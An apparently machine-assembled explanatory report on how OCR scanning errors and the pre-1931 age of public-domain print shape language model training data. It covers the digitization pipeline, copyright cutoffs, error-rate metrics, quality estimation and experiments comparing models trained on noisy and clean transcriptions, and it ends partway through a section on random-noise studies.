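# How scanning errors and the age of digitized print shape what language models know and value

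## How old print becomes training text

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples. Most of those examples come from the web, but some come from books and newspapers that libraries have scanned. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text, transcribed nearly all of those scanned pages, and it makes mistakes, especially on worn paper and crowded columns. Copyright keeps most recent books out of the collections that anyone may download, so those collections lean heavily towards the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A developer who uses them gets text that contains OCR errors and the facts and moral views of another period.

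Some researchers build vintage models, which are language models whose first stage of training uses only text from before a chosen year. Two vintage models from 2026 supply much of the evidence on what old print does to a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), trained on 260 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and predicts) of English text with a cutoff at the end of 1930. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Talkie's makers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing, which allows direct comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the other model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion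 parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text printed between 1700 and 1913. Harvard's library books supply 97.7% of that text.

### From the shelf to the model

Levine and colleagues print part of a page from L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as an example of the raw text they had to work with, and the same page can illustrate the steps here.

Printed pages are first scanned as images. Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006, and Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, count 394 million scanned pages, about 367 per volume. When they prepared the books for AI developers, they retrieved the images and the existing OCR text from Google, and they kept that text. Keeping the old text is common, because a library whose books were scanned fifteen or twenty years ago usually has OCR output of the same age, and rerunning OCR on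 hundreds of millions of pages is expensive.

OCR software assigns letters to the dark marks on the page. On the *Oz* page, it turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4" and "everything" into "everytliinff", with "li" in place of the h and "ff" in place of the g. Newspapers are harder still, because software that works straight across the page runs the columns together. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small image model to cut each page from Boston Public Library into separate items, 56 to a page on average. They then ran OCR on every item twice, once with Tesseract, a traditional open-source program, and once with a vision-language model, which generates a transcription from an image token by token. In an early test, Tesseract rendered a damaged notice about storage rooms as "Ste age Revs s may he found". The vision-language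 model returned clean wording, in part by guessing letters that the scan no longer showed. It guessed correctly in that case, but such guessing can also put wrong words into a text.

The next step is cleaning, much of which leaves misread letters uncorrected. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) describe cleaning Harvard's collection. Among other steps, they gave each accented letter one consistent encoding, dropped pages that had been scanned twice, rejoined words hyphenated across lines, and removed page numbers and running headers. They labelled tables of contents, indexes and similar sections but kept them, so that users could decide whether to use them. They chose not to correct individual OCR errors because they wanted to stay faithful to the source. The cleaned collection has 217 billion tokens, down from 242 billion, so about a tenth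 of the original count was presumably page numbers, headers, repeated text and broken words.

Other teams removed more text. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capitals or symbols. They also removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, because stamps and credits added by modern libraries would carry later information into a model whose training data is supposed to stop at 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and the models trained on it. The paper reports that no document in the corpus consisted mostly of noise, so the pipeline removes bad lines and keeps the rest of each document.

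A program called a tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, until it has a vocabulary of a set size. A frequent word such as "everything" normally ends up as one token. "Everytliinff" breaks into several, so garbled text takes up more tokens than clean text with the same content. Luo and colleagues built their own vocabulary of 32,000 tokens from their historical corpus, to keep modern words out of it. Corpus sizes quoted in tokens also depend on the tokenizer. Cargnelutti and colleagues tried five tokenizers on Harvard's full collection and got totals from 248 billion to 312 billion tokens for identical text.

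Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. This procedure does not mark "Cit4" as a mistake, so the model learns to predict it like any other text in the file. The same holds for outdated facts and prejudices. TypewriterLM went through its corpus about 2.6 times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, because usable text from before 1913 is scarce and repetition was the only way to train for longer.

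A model that has only been through pretraining continues whatever text a user gives it. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, but the standard training examples are all modern, which is a problem for vintage models. Levine and colleagues drew question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's attempts at various tasks, and finished with practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this leaves modern traces, and an earlier version of talkie answered in listicles after this process.

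Under Luo and colleagues' stricter rule, each answer could contain only words from a passage printed before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first 1,000 pairs, which human annotators reviewed, and a language model judge filtered the 287,860 pairs of a second set. The chat versions of both models are therefore partly products of the 2020s. The base versions, which stop after pretraining, are better evidence of what a model learns from the old text alone.

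### Why the open collections stop near 1930

US copyright on works of this age lasts until the end of the 95th calendar year after publication. A book from 1930 therefore entered the public domain on January 1, 2026, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, gave the current cutoff that April as January 1, 1931. The cutoff moves forward a year every January, so works from 1931 will follow in 2027. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as talkie's cutoff for this reason. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 1913 because the First World War broke out the following year.

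A single cutoff year only approximates the copyright boundary. Most European countries protect a work until 70 years after the author's death, so a curator needs to know who wrote a text and when that person died. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed or copyright-free text from many countries. The team matched authors against Wikidata to find these dates. For several national collections, including the Spanish and Dutch books, they kept only titles from before 1884. This cutoff allows for an author who lived 70 years after publication, plus 70 years of protection after death. Some of the newspapers in the collection are much more recent, with some US papers running to 1963 and some German ones to 1957. The US papers are probably free because copyrights of that period lapsed after 28 years unless the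 owner renewed them.

Harvard's team used the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library shared by research institutions, to decide which volumes to release. It released 983,004 of the 1,075,899 volumes on its list, or 91%. Because legal restrictions excluded only a small part of the collection, the age of the text depends mainly on what Google scanned at Harvard. Most of the volumes with usable dates come from the century before 1920.

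### How much training text is old print

Judging by published figures, scanned old print does not make up much of what general-purpose language models learn from, even though these collections are large. Langlais and colleagues put the training sets of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If a 36-trillion-token training set included all of Harvard's release once, the release's 242 billion tokens would make up about 0.7% of it. The same calculation for the other large open collections gives the following.

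| Collection | Tokens | Share of 14 trillion | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Library books | 242 billion | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Boston Public Library newspapers | 16.3 billion | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Common Corpus, cultural heritage part | 886 billion | 6.3% | 2.5% |

These numbers are rough because the collections do not all use the same tokenizer, which could change the figure in any row by about a quarter. The collections probably also overlap, since Common Corpus includes about two million books from the Internet Archive and Harvard's library must hold many of the same titles. Even so, all three collections together would equal only 3% of the larger training set and 8% of the smaller. The totals for general models date from 2025, and newer models probably use more text, which would make these shares smaller.

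Actual use can be much lower. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, itemizes the model's pretraining mix. The only source made up of old books is PG-19, a set of Project Gutenberg texts from before 1919, which accounts for 0.08% of the tokens. Volunteers proofread Gutenberg's texts, so PG-19 is mostly free of raw OCR. The web pages in the mix may also contain some digitized print that libraries have put online, but the breakdown does not list it separately.

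Harvard's books entered the same model later. Its developers added a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, using 2.7 trillion tokens in four steps. During this stage they raised the length of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000. Training for that requires very long documents, and the web has few. Harvard's collection has some 629,000 volumes of more than 100,000 tokens each, and according to *K2-V2* it provided most of the long-document data. For the last step, 131 billion tokens, the developers relied mainly on code and books because reasoning examples of that length are scarce. Old public-domain books can thus be a negligible share of a model's total training data and still supply much of the long prose it is trained on.

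Old print makes up a large share of the training text for developers who restrict themselves to open text. The cultural heritage part of Common Corpus accounts for 44% of its tokens and 50% of its words; the token share is lower because computer code inflates the token count of the rest. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and they say it is only large enough for small models. For the vintage models, the share of old print is close to 100% by design. Old print therefore has the largest share in the training of small open models and research models, and in the long-document stage of at least one larger model. Lowry-Duda and colleagues list talkie, TypewriterLM and K2-V2 as models trained on Harvard's books.

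### What is known about the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories have generally published much less about their data than this, sometimes a token total and sometimes broad categories of source, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for their models. Litigation has revealed some of the missing information. *Anthropic is "destructively scanning" millions of books. Should you care?* (Bruggeman, 2026) describes filings in a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic that became public in January 2026. They revealed an internal plan, Project Panama, to buy printed books in bulk, slice off the spines, scan the loose pages and throw the paper away. The company wanted its models to learn "how to write well" from edited prose rather than "low-quality internet speak".

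A second account, *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, adds that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of used books from 2024 on, and that the method could process between 500,000 and 2 million of them in six months. The court treated the scanning as a change of format, in which each digital copy replaced a destroyed paper copy, and held that training on the books was fair use. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a separate claim over pirated e-books it had downloaded. It kept all the scans in a permanent internal library but used only a small part of them as training data.

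Both accounts are second-hand, and the number of books matters less here than their age. Huxiu reports that Anthropic catalogued the books by ISBN, which publishers began to use only around 1970, so most of them are probably fairly recent. A company that can afford to buy and scan books can include those published after 1930, and each modern book it adds makes its training text more recent on average. Other companies seem to be doing the same. Huxiu reports that brokers now offer to buy millions of books for unnamed AI clients, and that printings from before 2022 are in demand because they contain no AI-written text.

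## Measuring the errors in scanned text

To find out how accurate a scanned text is, a curator needs a ground truth, which is a transcription of the same pages that people have made or checked by hand. The standard measure is the character error rate (CER). A program finds the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the OCR text into the ground truth, then divides it by the length of the ground truth:

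CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of characters to replace, D the number to delete and I the number to insert. N is the number of characters in the ground truth, spaces included. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters.

*OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) includes an extract from an eighteenth-century book that ends "if the gneralfcope of it be not obvio',s to conception". The page must have read "if the general scope of it be not obvious to conception", which has 55 characters, including spaces. Five changes correct the scanned text: insert an e, insert a space, replace f with s, replace the apostrophe with u, and delete the comma. The character error rate (CER) is therefore 5/55, or 9%. Three of the eleven words ("general", "scope" and "obvious") are wrong or missing, so the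 word error rate (WER) is 3/11, or 27%.

Some studies report accuracy instead, which is 1 minus the error rate. Accuracy can fall below zero, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) points out, because software that inserts enough spurious text can make more errors than the page has characters.

### Why the two rates differ

A single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the WER is normally the higher of the two. Suppose that every letter had the same chance c of being wrong, whatever happened to its neighbours. A word of L letters would then come out right with probability (1 − c)^L, which gives

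WER = 1 − (1 − c)^L

With a CER of 7% and five-letter words, the formula gives a WER of about 30%. Real collections have lower WERs than the formula predicts. Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO) holds more than 180,000 scanned books and pamphlets, and the ECCO-TCP project carefully transcribed 2,473 of them by hand. On those books, Kanerva and colleagues measured a CER of 7% and a WER of 22%. Their character counts imply words of about five letters, so word length does not explain the difference. In a set of Finnish newspapers, where words average about seven letters, they measured a CER of 9% and a WER of 28%, while the formula predicts a WER of 48%.

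Errors therefore cluster, partly within words. A wrong word in ECCO-TCP has about 1.6 wrong letters on average, compared with 1.15 if errors were independent. Differences between pages also lower the average WER for a given average CER. If half the pages in a collection had a CER of 1% and the other half 13%, the mean would still be 7%, but the formula would give a WER of 27.5% instead of 30%. Pages do differ this much. The extract above comes from a passage with a CER of 4%, and Kanerva and colleagues print another, at 19%, that begins "bke up at Sx in the Mo.r aig." *Enriching Historical Records* (2025) found that the gap between CER and WER also varied from volume to volume, depending on whether errors were spread across many words or concentrated in a few.

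A given error rate does less harm to a training set when the errors are concentrated on some pages. If 22% of words were wrong and the errors fell at random, fewer than one twenty-word sentence in a hundred would be free of errors. If the same errors were concentrated on bad pages, many pages would be nearly clean and some would be close to noise, and a curator could remove the noisy pages without losing much good text. Collection-wide averages of CER and WER don't distinguish these cases, so a curator should keep the score of every page.

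### Error rates in existing collections

Few collections have enough ground truth to calculate a reliable error rate. The Finnish pages that Kanerva and colleagues used come from 188 newspapers and journals from 1836 to 1918, all printed in Fraktur, the angular type once common in German and Nordic printing. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko (2025) ran three conventional OCR systems on 100 pages from Russian books printed between 1750 and 1800. These books use the Civil type that Peter the Great introduced, which includes several letters that Russian has since dropped.

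| Material | OCR system | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| English books, 18th century (ECCO-TCP) | Publisher's original OCR | 7% | 22% |
| Finnish newspapers and journals, 1836–1918 | ABBYY FineReader 7/8 | 9% | 28% |
| Russian books, 1750–1800 | Tesseract | 21.55% | not given |
| Russian books, 1750–1800 | Transkribus | 26.93% | not given |
| Russian books, 1750–1800 | Surya | 45.96% | not given |

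The Russian rates come from new test runs, whereas the English and Finnish rates describe text that libraries and researchers already use. Much of the difference probably comes from unfamiliar type, since a model that Levchenko trained on 575 pages of the same kind of print had a CER of 1.83%.

The ECCO-TCP rates are probably too favourable. Kanerva and colleagues discarded 8.6% of the pages because some stretch of the OCR text hardly matched the transcription. Typical causes were very noisy output, columns in the wrong order and missing regions of the page, which are the faults a curator most needs to know about. They also converted the long s (ſ), an old form of s that looks like an f, to an ordinary s before scoring, so confusing the two forms did not count as an error, though misreading a long s as f did. Liimatta (2023) summarizes an earlier comparison in *Effect of data quality on the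 automated identification of register features*. It found that 74% of the OCR words on an average ECCO page were correct and that the OCR text contained 81% of the words on the page. Liimatta blames black-and-white microfilm scans and software not adapted to eighteenth-century type.

The available figures are much rougher for the large newspaper collections that developers train on. Pleias, the French company that assembled Common Corpus, wrote in *Post-OCR-Correction* that most of the corpus's texts had many errors, often at least one in every ten words. That suggests a WER of often 10% or more, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

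*How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?* (Bubula, Baierer and colleagues, 2025) cites library rules of thumb that treat a CER below 10% as good and a WER of up to 20% as acceptable. ECCO-TCP meets the character threshold but not the word threshold. These thresholds come from uses such as full-text search, where a reader can still find a page if one mention of a name is legible, so meeting them doesn't show that a text is good enough to train on.

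### Kinds of error

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two recognition models on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Roughly 80% of each model's errors could be fixed by changing only one or two characters. Many of these errors come from characters that look alike, such as long s and f. The joined letters "ct" can look like "&", which turned "picture" into "pi&ure" in the ECCO extract. A substantial share of the errors produced valid words, which a spelling check cannot catch. One model read "revolting barons" as "revolted barons". It also read "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced", which changes the meaning.

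OCR misreads some letters more often than others, so errors do not fall evenly across the vocabulary. Liimatta counted grammatical features in ECCO's OCR text and in the clean transcriptions. As a group, the words "must", "should" and "ought" appeared too rarely in the OCR text even where its quality was highest, possibly because of the long s in "must" and "should". Other features appeared too often. For example, poor OCR adds stray capital I's, which the program counted as the pronoun. A model trained on such text would be exposed to the same distorted frequencies.

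Scanning errors can add or drop spaces, which splits words or runs them together, as in "gneralfcope". This also distorts word counts, because each stray space creates an extra "word". Liimatta therefore measured frequencies per character instead of per word, and curators who compare the sizes of noisy collections should count characters too.

Merged columns are harder to score. Beyene and Dancy (2026) write in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* that a system that transcribes every character but scrambles the columns still gets a perfect CER. Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026) argue in *The Character Error Vector* that CER becomes undefined when the software has divided the page wrongly. The disagreement seems to come from what the evaluator compares, but CER doesn't describe the layout fault either way. Scrambled columns don't raise the CER when the text is scored line by line,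 and they make it enormous when the text is scored as one long string, even if every letter is right.

Bourne and colleagues propose comparing how often each character appears on the page and in the OCR text, regardless of order, and separating errors in dividing the page from errors in recognizing characters. Beyene and Dancy found that most OCR studies report only character and word error rates. But a sentence that jumps between two newspaper articles is arguably worse training material than one with a misspelled word.

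Running headers and page numbers cause a similar problem, since the software reads them correctly but places them in the middle of any sentence that continues onto the next page. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small classifier to find them in the first release of Harvard's books. In about 335 million pages, it labelled only 4.6 million lines as running headers and 7 million as page numbers, so it must have missed nearly all of them and left them for the later cleaning to remove.

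### Estimating quality without a ground truth

Transcribing a million books by hand to check them is impractical, so curators also use measures that need only the OCR output. The simplest is the share of words that appear in a dictionary. With a modern dictionary, this measure counts old spellings and rare names as errors, and with any dictionary it misses errors that form real words, such as "merely" for "rigorously". Vesalainen and colleagues built a word list from eighteenth-century texts to avoid the first problem, but Bubula and colleagues note that machine-readable historical dictionaries are scarce or nonexistent for many periods.

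**Engine confidence.** OCR programs usually give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. Bubula and colleagues compared these scores with real WERs on three small sets of transcribed pages. With Tesseract, higher confidence went with fewer errors, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.95. They fitted a line to each set so that a curator could estimate WER from confidence. But a mean confidence of 0.79 corresponds to a WER of about 7% on two of the sets and about 25% on the third, for which they used a different Tesseract model. With another engine, Eynollah, confidence explained only 19% of the variation in WER on one set. The scores are therefore useful only after calibration on similar pages with the same software.

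The team also applied Tesseract to almost five million pages from the Berlin State Library, mostly German works in Fraktur. Mean confidence rose from 0.71 for the seventeenth century to 0.79 for the eighteenth and 0.85 for the nineteenth. Those scores would correspond to WERs of roughly 40%, 25% and 15% under the team's calibration for this Tesseract model. The nineteenth-century estimate is the least certain, because the 348 calibration pages seem to come from earlier books. The works also had single columns, so these rates do not apply to newspapers.

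**Language detection.** Pleias' *OCRoscope* is a free program that relies on a weakness of an old language detector. The detector can identify the language of a long garbled passage, because enough good words survive, but it often fails on a short one. OCRoscope cuts a text into runs of seven words and reports the share of runs that the detector assigns to the same language as the whole text. In a French newspaper of January 1793, the detector failed on 41% of runs, including "n k M p v riote Thorild", so the text scored 59%. The French National Library's estimate for the whole document was 85%. The figures differ partly because the library counted valid words, while OCRoscope counts runs of words. Langlais and colleagues, who used OCRoscope on Common Corpus, found it less accurate on texts with few errors. They also trained a 400-million-parameter model to label individual errors, which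 is more accurate but costs more to run.

On Harvard's books, Google's OCR quality score averages 88.38 out of 100 and OCRoscope's averages 88.16. But when the volumes are sorted by decade, the two scores are about 10 points apart for the eighteenth and twentieth centuries, and Cargnelutti and colleagues could not fully explain why. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that either score is right.

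**Tokenizability.** Because garbled words take up more tokens, the number of tokens per word is a rough sign of noise. Cargnelutti and colleagues turned it into a score from 0 to 100, called tokenizability, that measures how close a text comes to 1.25 tokens per word with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer. English volumes that scored below 30 turned out to be mainly tables, graphs and sheet music. Lowry-Duda and colleagues give averages by language for the raw text and for the text after both rounds of cleaning:

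| Language | Raw OCR text | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.05 | 97.65 |
| Spanish | 76.88 | 81.69 |
| French | 75.15 | 80.34 |
| German | 71.41 | 76.44 |
| Italian | 71.16 | 75.15 |

Most of the gap in scores between Harvard's English and German text more likely comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary favours English, and from German's long compound words than from noisier German text. If noise were the main cause, cleaning should have narrowed the gap, but it grew from 18.6 points to 21.2. Type does not seem to be the main cause either. Many German books of the period are in Fraktur, but Italian books, which are in ordinary roman type, score slightly lower than German ones.

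Misread letters may still account for some of the gap, because the cleaning removed headers and broken hyphenation but did not correct letters. A curator could find out how much by running the tokenizer on proofread German books from the same period. Any gap with English that remained would be due to the language and the tokenizer, and the rest would be due to scanning errors. Until someone does this, the score is reliable only for comparing volumes in the same language.

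**Bits per byte.** This measure uses a language model to judge how predictable a text is. A token to which the model gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token with probability 1/16 costs four. Bits per byte (BPB) is the total divided by the size of the text in bytes, where a plain English letter takes one byte:

BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

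B is the number of bytes, and the sum runs over every token xₜ, each predicted from the tokens before it. Dividing by bytes makes the score depend less on the tokenizer. Lowry-Duda and colleagues scored nearly 1.4 billion paragraphs of Harvard's books with a small modern model, Qwen3-0.6B, using about 2,000 hours of graphics processor time. The median score was 1.51.

The highest scores went mostly to garbled text, but the lowest score in the collection, 0.03, also belongs to an OCR failure. In an index of patents from 1906, the software read one column of a table as a single block, producing a paragraph that repeats "General Electric Company" over and over. Correctly scanned text can also score high if it is mathematical, old or in a rare language, since the model learned mostly from modern writing.

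For these reasons, Lowry-Duda and colleagues advise comparing paragraphs within a book instead of setting one cutoff for the whole collection. The plain-text version they provide keeps only paragraphs between the 10th and 90th percentiles of each volume. This removes both kinds of failure, but it also drops about a fifth of the paragraphs in every book, even if the book is clean.

### Drawing a sample

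None of these substitutes replaces a ground truth, but a small one can calibrate them. A curator could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the collection by language, period, typeface and kind of document. OCR-D, a German project on OCR for historical print, recommends reporting results separately for page types and classes of document.
2. In each group, pick volumes at random, then one or two random pages from each volume.
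3. Decide in advance how to treat long s, joined letters, hyphens at line ends and running headers.
4. Transcribe the pages from the images, and have a second person check them.
5. Compute CER and WER for every page, and count merged columns and misplaced headers separately.
6. Compare the WERs with the engine's confidence scores on the same pages, and use the relationship to estimate the error rate of the rest of the group.

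The number of volumes matters more than the number of pages, because pages from one book share the same type, paper and scanner. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which ranks OCR models on old natural-history books, has 2,165 transcribed pages from only six volumes. It therefore calculates uncertainty by resampling volumes, which gives wide ranges. Suppose, for example, that the WER of individual pages has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that a fifth of the variance lies between volumes. A sample of 100 pages would then have a margin of error of about 3 points if each page came from a different volume, but about 6 if the sample had 20 pages from each of five volumes.

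The averaging method can also change the measured error rate. If a 20-word title page is entirely misread and a 380-word page of prose has 5% of its words wrong, the mean of the two page scores is 52.5%, but only 39 of the 400 words, about 10%, are wrong. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* gives every document equal weight, which suits an archive where each item matters. Because a model learns from words rather than pages, the error rate across all words is the better choice for training data.

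Nearly empty pages need a separate score, because some models on the *BHL OCR Leaderboard* that read full pages well invent long passages on blank or sparse ones. A random sample may contain too few such pages to reveal this. Names also need a separate score, because a text can have a low CER and still get many of its people and places wrong. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) measures how well OCR preserves names. A curator who wants a model to learn facts from old newspapers should check the names and dates in the sample before trusting the overall rate.

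## What scanning errors cost a model in training

A text's error rate does not show how much worse a model will be for training on it. The most direct evidence comes from talkie's makers, who trained models on good and bad transcriptions of the same old texts and found that the bad ones made the models much worse. Other researchers have mixed random noise into clean text, and some found that it did almost no harm. Both results can be right because scanning errors and random noise do different kinds of damage.

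### How an error affects learning

On the *Oz* page, the Scarecrow remarks that "everything is green here, while in the country of the Munchkins" the favourite colour was blue. The OCR text has "everytliinff is ere, while inthe country of the Mui". A tokenizer with a typical English vocabulary would divide the start of each version roughly like this, though the exact pieces vary from one vocabulary to another:

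| Version | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | everything / is / green / here / , / while / in / the / country | 9 |
| OCR | every / t / li / in / ff / is / ere / , / while / in / the / country | 12 |

The OCR version takes a third more tokens and has lost the word "green". Developers budget training in tokens, so training on garbled pages covers less text for the same money. The effect is milder over a whole collection than on this page. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, one tokenizer averages 3.35 bytes per token on scanned Polish text and 3.75 on hand-transcribed literature, so the scans need about 12% more tokens for the same number of bytes. Some of that gap must come from the texts themselves, because the scans are mostly periodicals in old spelling and the transcriptions are literary works in modernized spelling.

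Scanning errors also add tokens that are hard to predict. After "every", a trained model gives a new word such as "day" a much higher probability than a stray "t". If the probability of the "t" is 1/1,000, that token carries about 10 bits of surprise, compared with 0.15 bits for a token with a probability of 0.9. Training pushes the model towards the token that actually followed, with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is therefore about ten times as strong for the stray "t" as for the predictable token, although the "t" carries no useful information about English.

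Some scanning errors are regular enough for a model to learn. If scans misread the long s in "some" as an f often enough, the model can treat "fome" as a second spelling of the word. But this uses parameters that could have stored something else, and it splits the examples of one word between the correct spelling and several rarer ones.

Errors also damage the context of nearby words. A model learns what a word means from the words around it, and it uses each token to predict the ones that follow. The scan of the *Oz* page lost "green" and "blue was", so a model could not learn from it which colour belongs to which country, even if it correctly inferred every misspelled word.

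Scrambled layout does this on a larger scale. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, one annotator tried to correct twenty passages of about 400 characters each by hand. Eleven were easy, with a CER of 0.68% and a WER of 4.71%. The annotator could not correct the other nine, because lines from two columns alternated, or a clause broke off and a different article began. The cleaning program had passed these lines because each looked fine by itself. The sample is small, so the true share of such text could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds. The annotator also worked without the page images, which might have made some of the nine passages correctable. Still, a CER below 1% on the readable passages suggests that scattered wrong letters are the smaller problem in that corpus.

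### Talkie's comparison of three transcriptions

Levine and colleagues trained models on three versions of the same pre-1931 texts. One was the raw output of conventional OCR software. Another was that output after cleaning with regular expressions, which are pattern rules that find particular strings of characters and delete or replace them. The last was a human transcription. They held the amount of computing constant and averaged the results over 63 evaluations:

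| Training text | Average learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Raw OCR | 30% |
| OCR cleaned with pattern rules | 68% |
| Human transcription | 100% |

The paper rounds 68% up to 70% in its text and does not define "learning efficiency", the label on its chart. It says that, for a given amount of compute, the model trained on raw OCR reaches 30% of the "performance" of the model trained on human transcriptions, which could mean several things.

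The word "efficiency" best fits the reading that raw OCR text makes computing 30% as effective, so a developer would need about 3.3 times as much computing to reach the same result, or 1.5 times as much with cleaned text. The 30% could also refer to the improvement over guessing. On a test with four choices per question, guessing gives 25%, so if the model trained on human transcriptions scored 50%, the model trained on raw OCR text would score 32.5%. The figure probably does not refer to the raw test score, because 30% of 50% is 15%, which is worse than guessing.

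These readings imply very different losses. A standard formula from 2022, which Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, take as their starting point, predicts a model's loss, or average surprise per token, from its size and its data:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss in natural-logarithm units instead of bits. With talkie's 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.10. If scanning errors made those tokens only 30% as useful, the effective D would fall to 78 billion and the loss would rise to about 2.20. These are rough estimates because the constants come from other data, but they show that "30% efficiency" and "a 5% higher loss" could describe the same model.

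Levine and colleagues also leave out most of what a curator would need to apply the result elsewhere. They do not give the size of the models, the amount of text, the titles, the cleaning rules, the list of evaluations or a margin of error. The most important omission is the error rate of the raw OCR, because without it nobody can tell whether 30% applies to a collection with a WER of 10% or 40%. Texts that already have human transcriptions are probably mostly well-known books, which have simple layouts, so a model trained on newspapers might lose more.

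The 68% may be the most useful number. Pattern rules can remove stray symbols and junk lines, but they usually cannot work out what a misread word was. They still recovered 38 of the 70 missing points, so more than half of the loss seems to have come from damage that a curator can repair easily, without going back to the page image. The other 32 points must come from misread letters, missing words and jumbled columns, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The extra tokens in garbled text can explain only a little of the total loss. Even if every page needed a third more tokens, as the phrase from *Oz* did, the model would have read only a quarter less text.

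Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR also partly explains why talkie performs worse than its modern twin, and they are building a new OCR system to retranscribe the corpus.

### An earlier comparison on small corpora

Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, had already trained models from scratch on OCR text and on corrected versions of the same documents. They used sets from two competitions in correcting OCR output:

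| Language | Characters | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |
| English | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| French | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| German | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |

They tested six kinds of model. PPMI counts which words occur near each other. CBOW, Skip-gram and GloVe give each word one fixed list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. BERT and ALBERT are transformers, like current language models, and their representation of a word depends on the words around it.

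For each word, Todorov and Colavizza made two lists of the k most similar words, one from the model trained on OCR text and one from the model trained on corrected text. The overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by k. If the two lists for "ship" have ten words each and share five, the overlap is 0.5.

Overlap was much lower where the OCR was worse. For French, the best models' neighbour lists overlapped by more than 80% when each list held the closest 5% of the vocabulary. For German, they reached 80% only when each list held 55% of the vocabulary, and two random lists of that length would already overlap by 55%. The simpler models generally did better than the transformers, except in German, where BERT and ALBERT did best. The German corpus was the largest and had some of the worst OCR.

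That exception is one reason not to conclude that transformers are especially fragile. BERT had 108 million parameters, but even the German corpus has only a few million tokens, a tiny fraction of what talkie was trained on. Two transformers trained on so little text would probably differ somewhat even if both texts were clean, which would lower their overlap. Todorov and Colavizza also gave BERT single words without a sentence around them, to make the comparison fair to the simpler models, which removed BERT's main advantage.

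The measure also covers only words that appear in both versions of the corpus, so it leaves out any word that the OCR software garbled every time. It can show that two models differ, but not which one is better at any task. Todorov and Colavizza say their study needs a companion that measures performance on practical tasks, and talkie's 63 evaluations do this at least in part.

### Why random noise gives different results

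Two experiments with random noise seem to contradict talkie's result. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added sequences of random tokens to about 8 billion tokens of web text and trained models of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on the mixture. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. On text from Wikipedia and a repository of scientific papers, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the one trained without it. On four text classification tests, the model trained without noise averaged 71.2% and the one trained with 20% noise averaged 71.3%.

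Ru and colleagues added noise without damaging any of the clean text. Their training runs covered about 197 billion tokens, so the clean model was trained on its corpus about 25 times, and even the model with the most noise was trained on every clean document about 20 times. An OCR error, by contrast, replaces text that was on the page, and further passes over the damaged text do not recover it.

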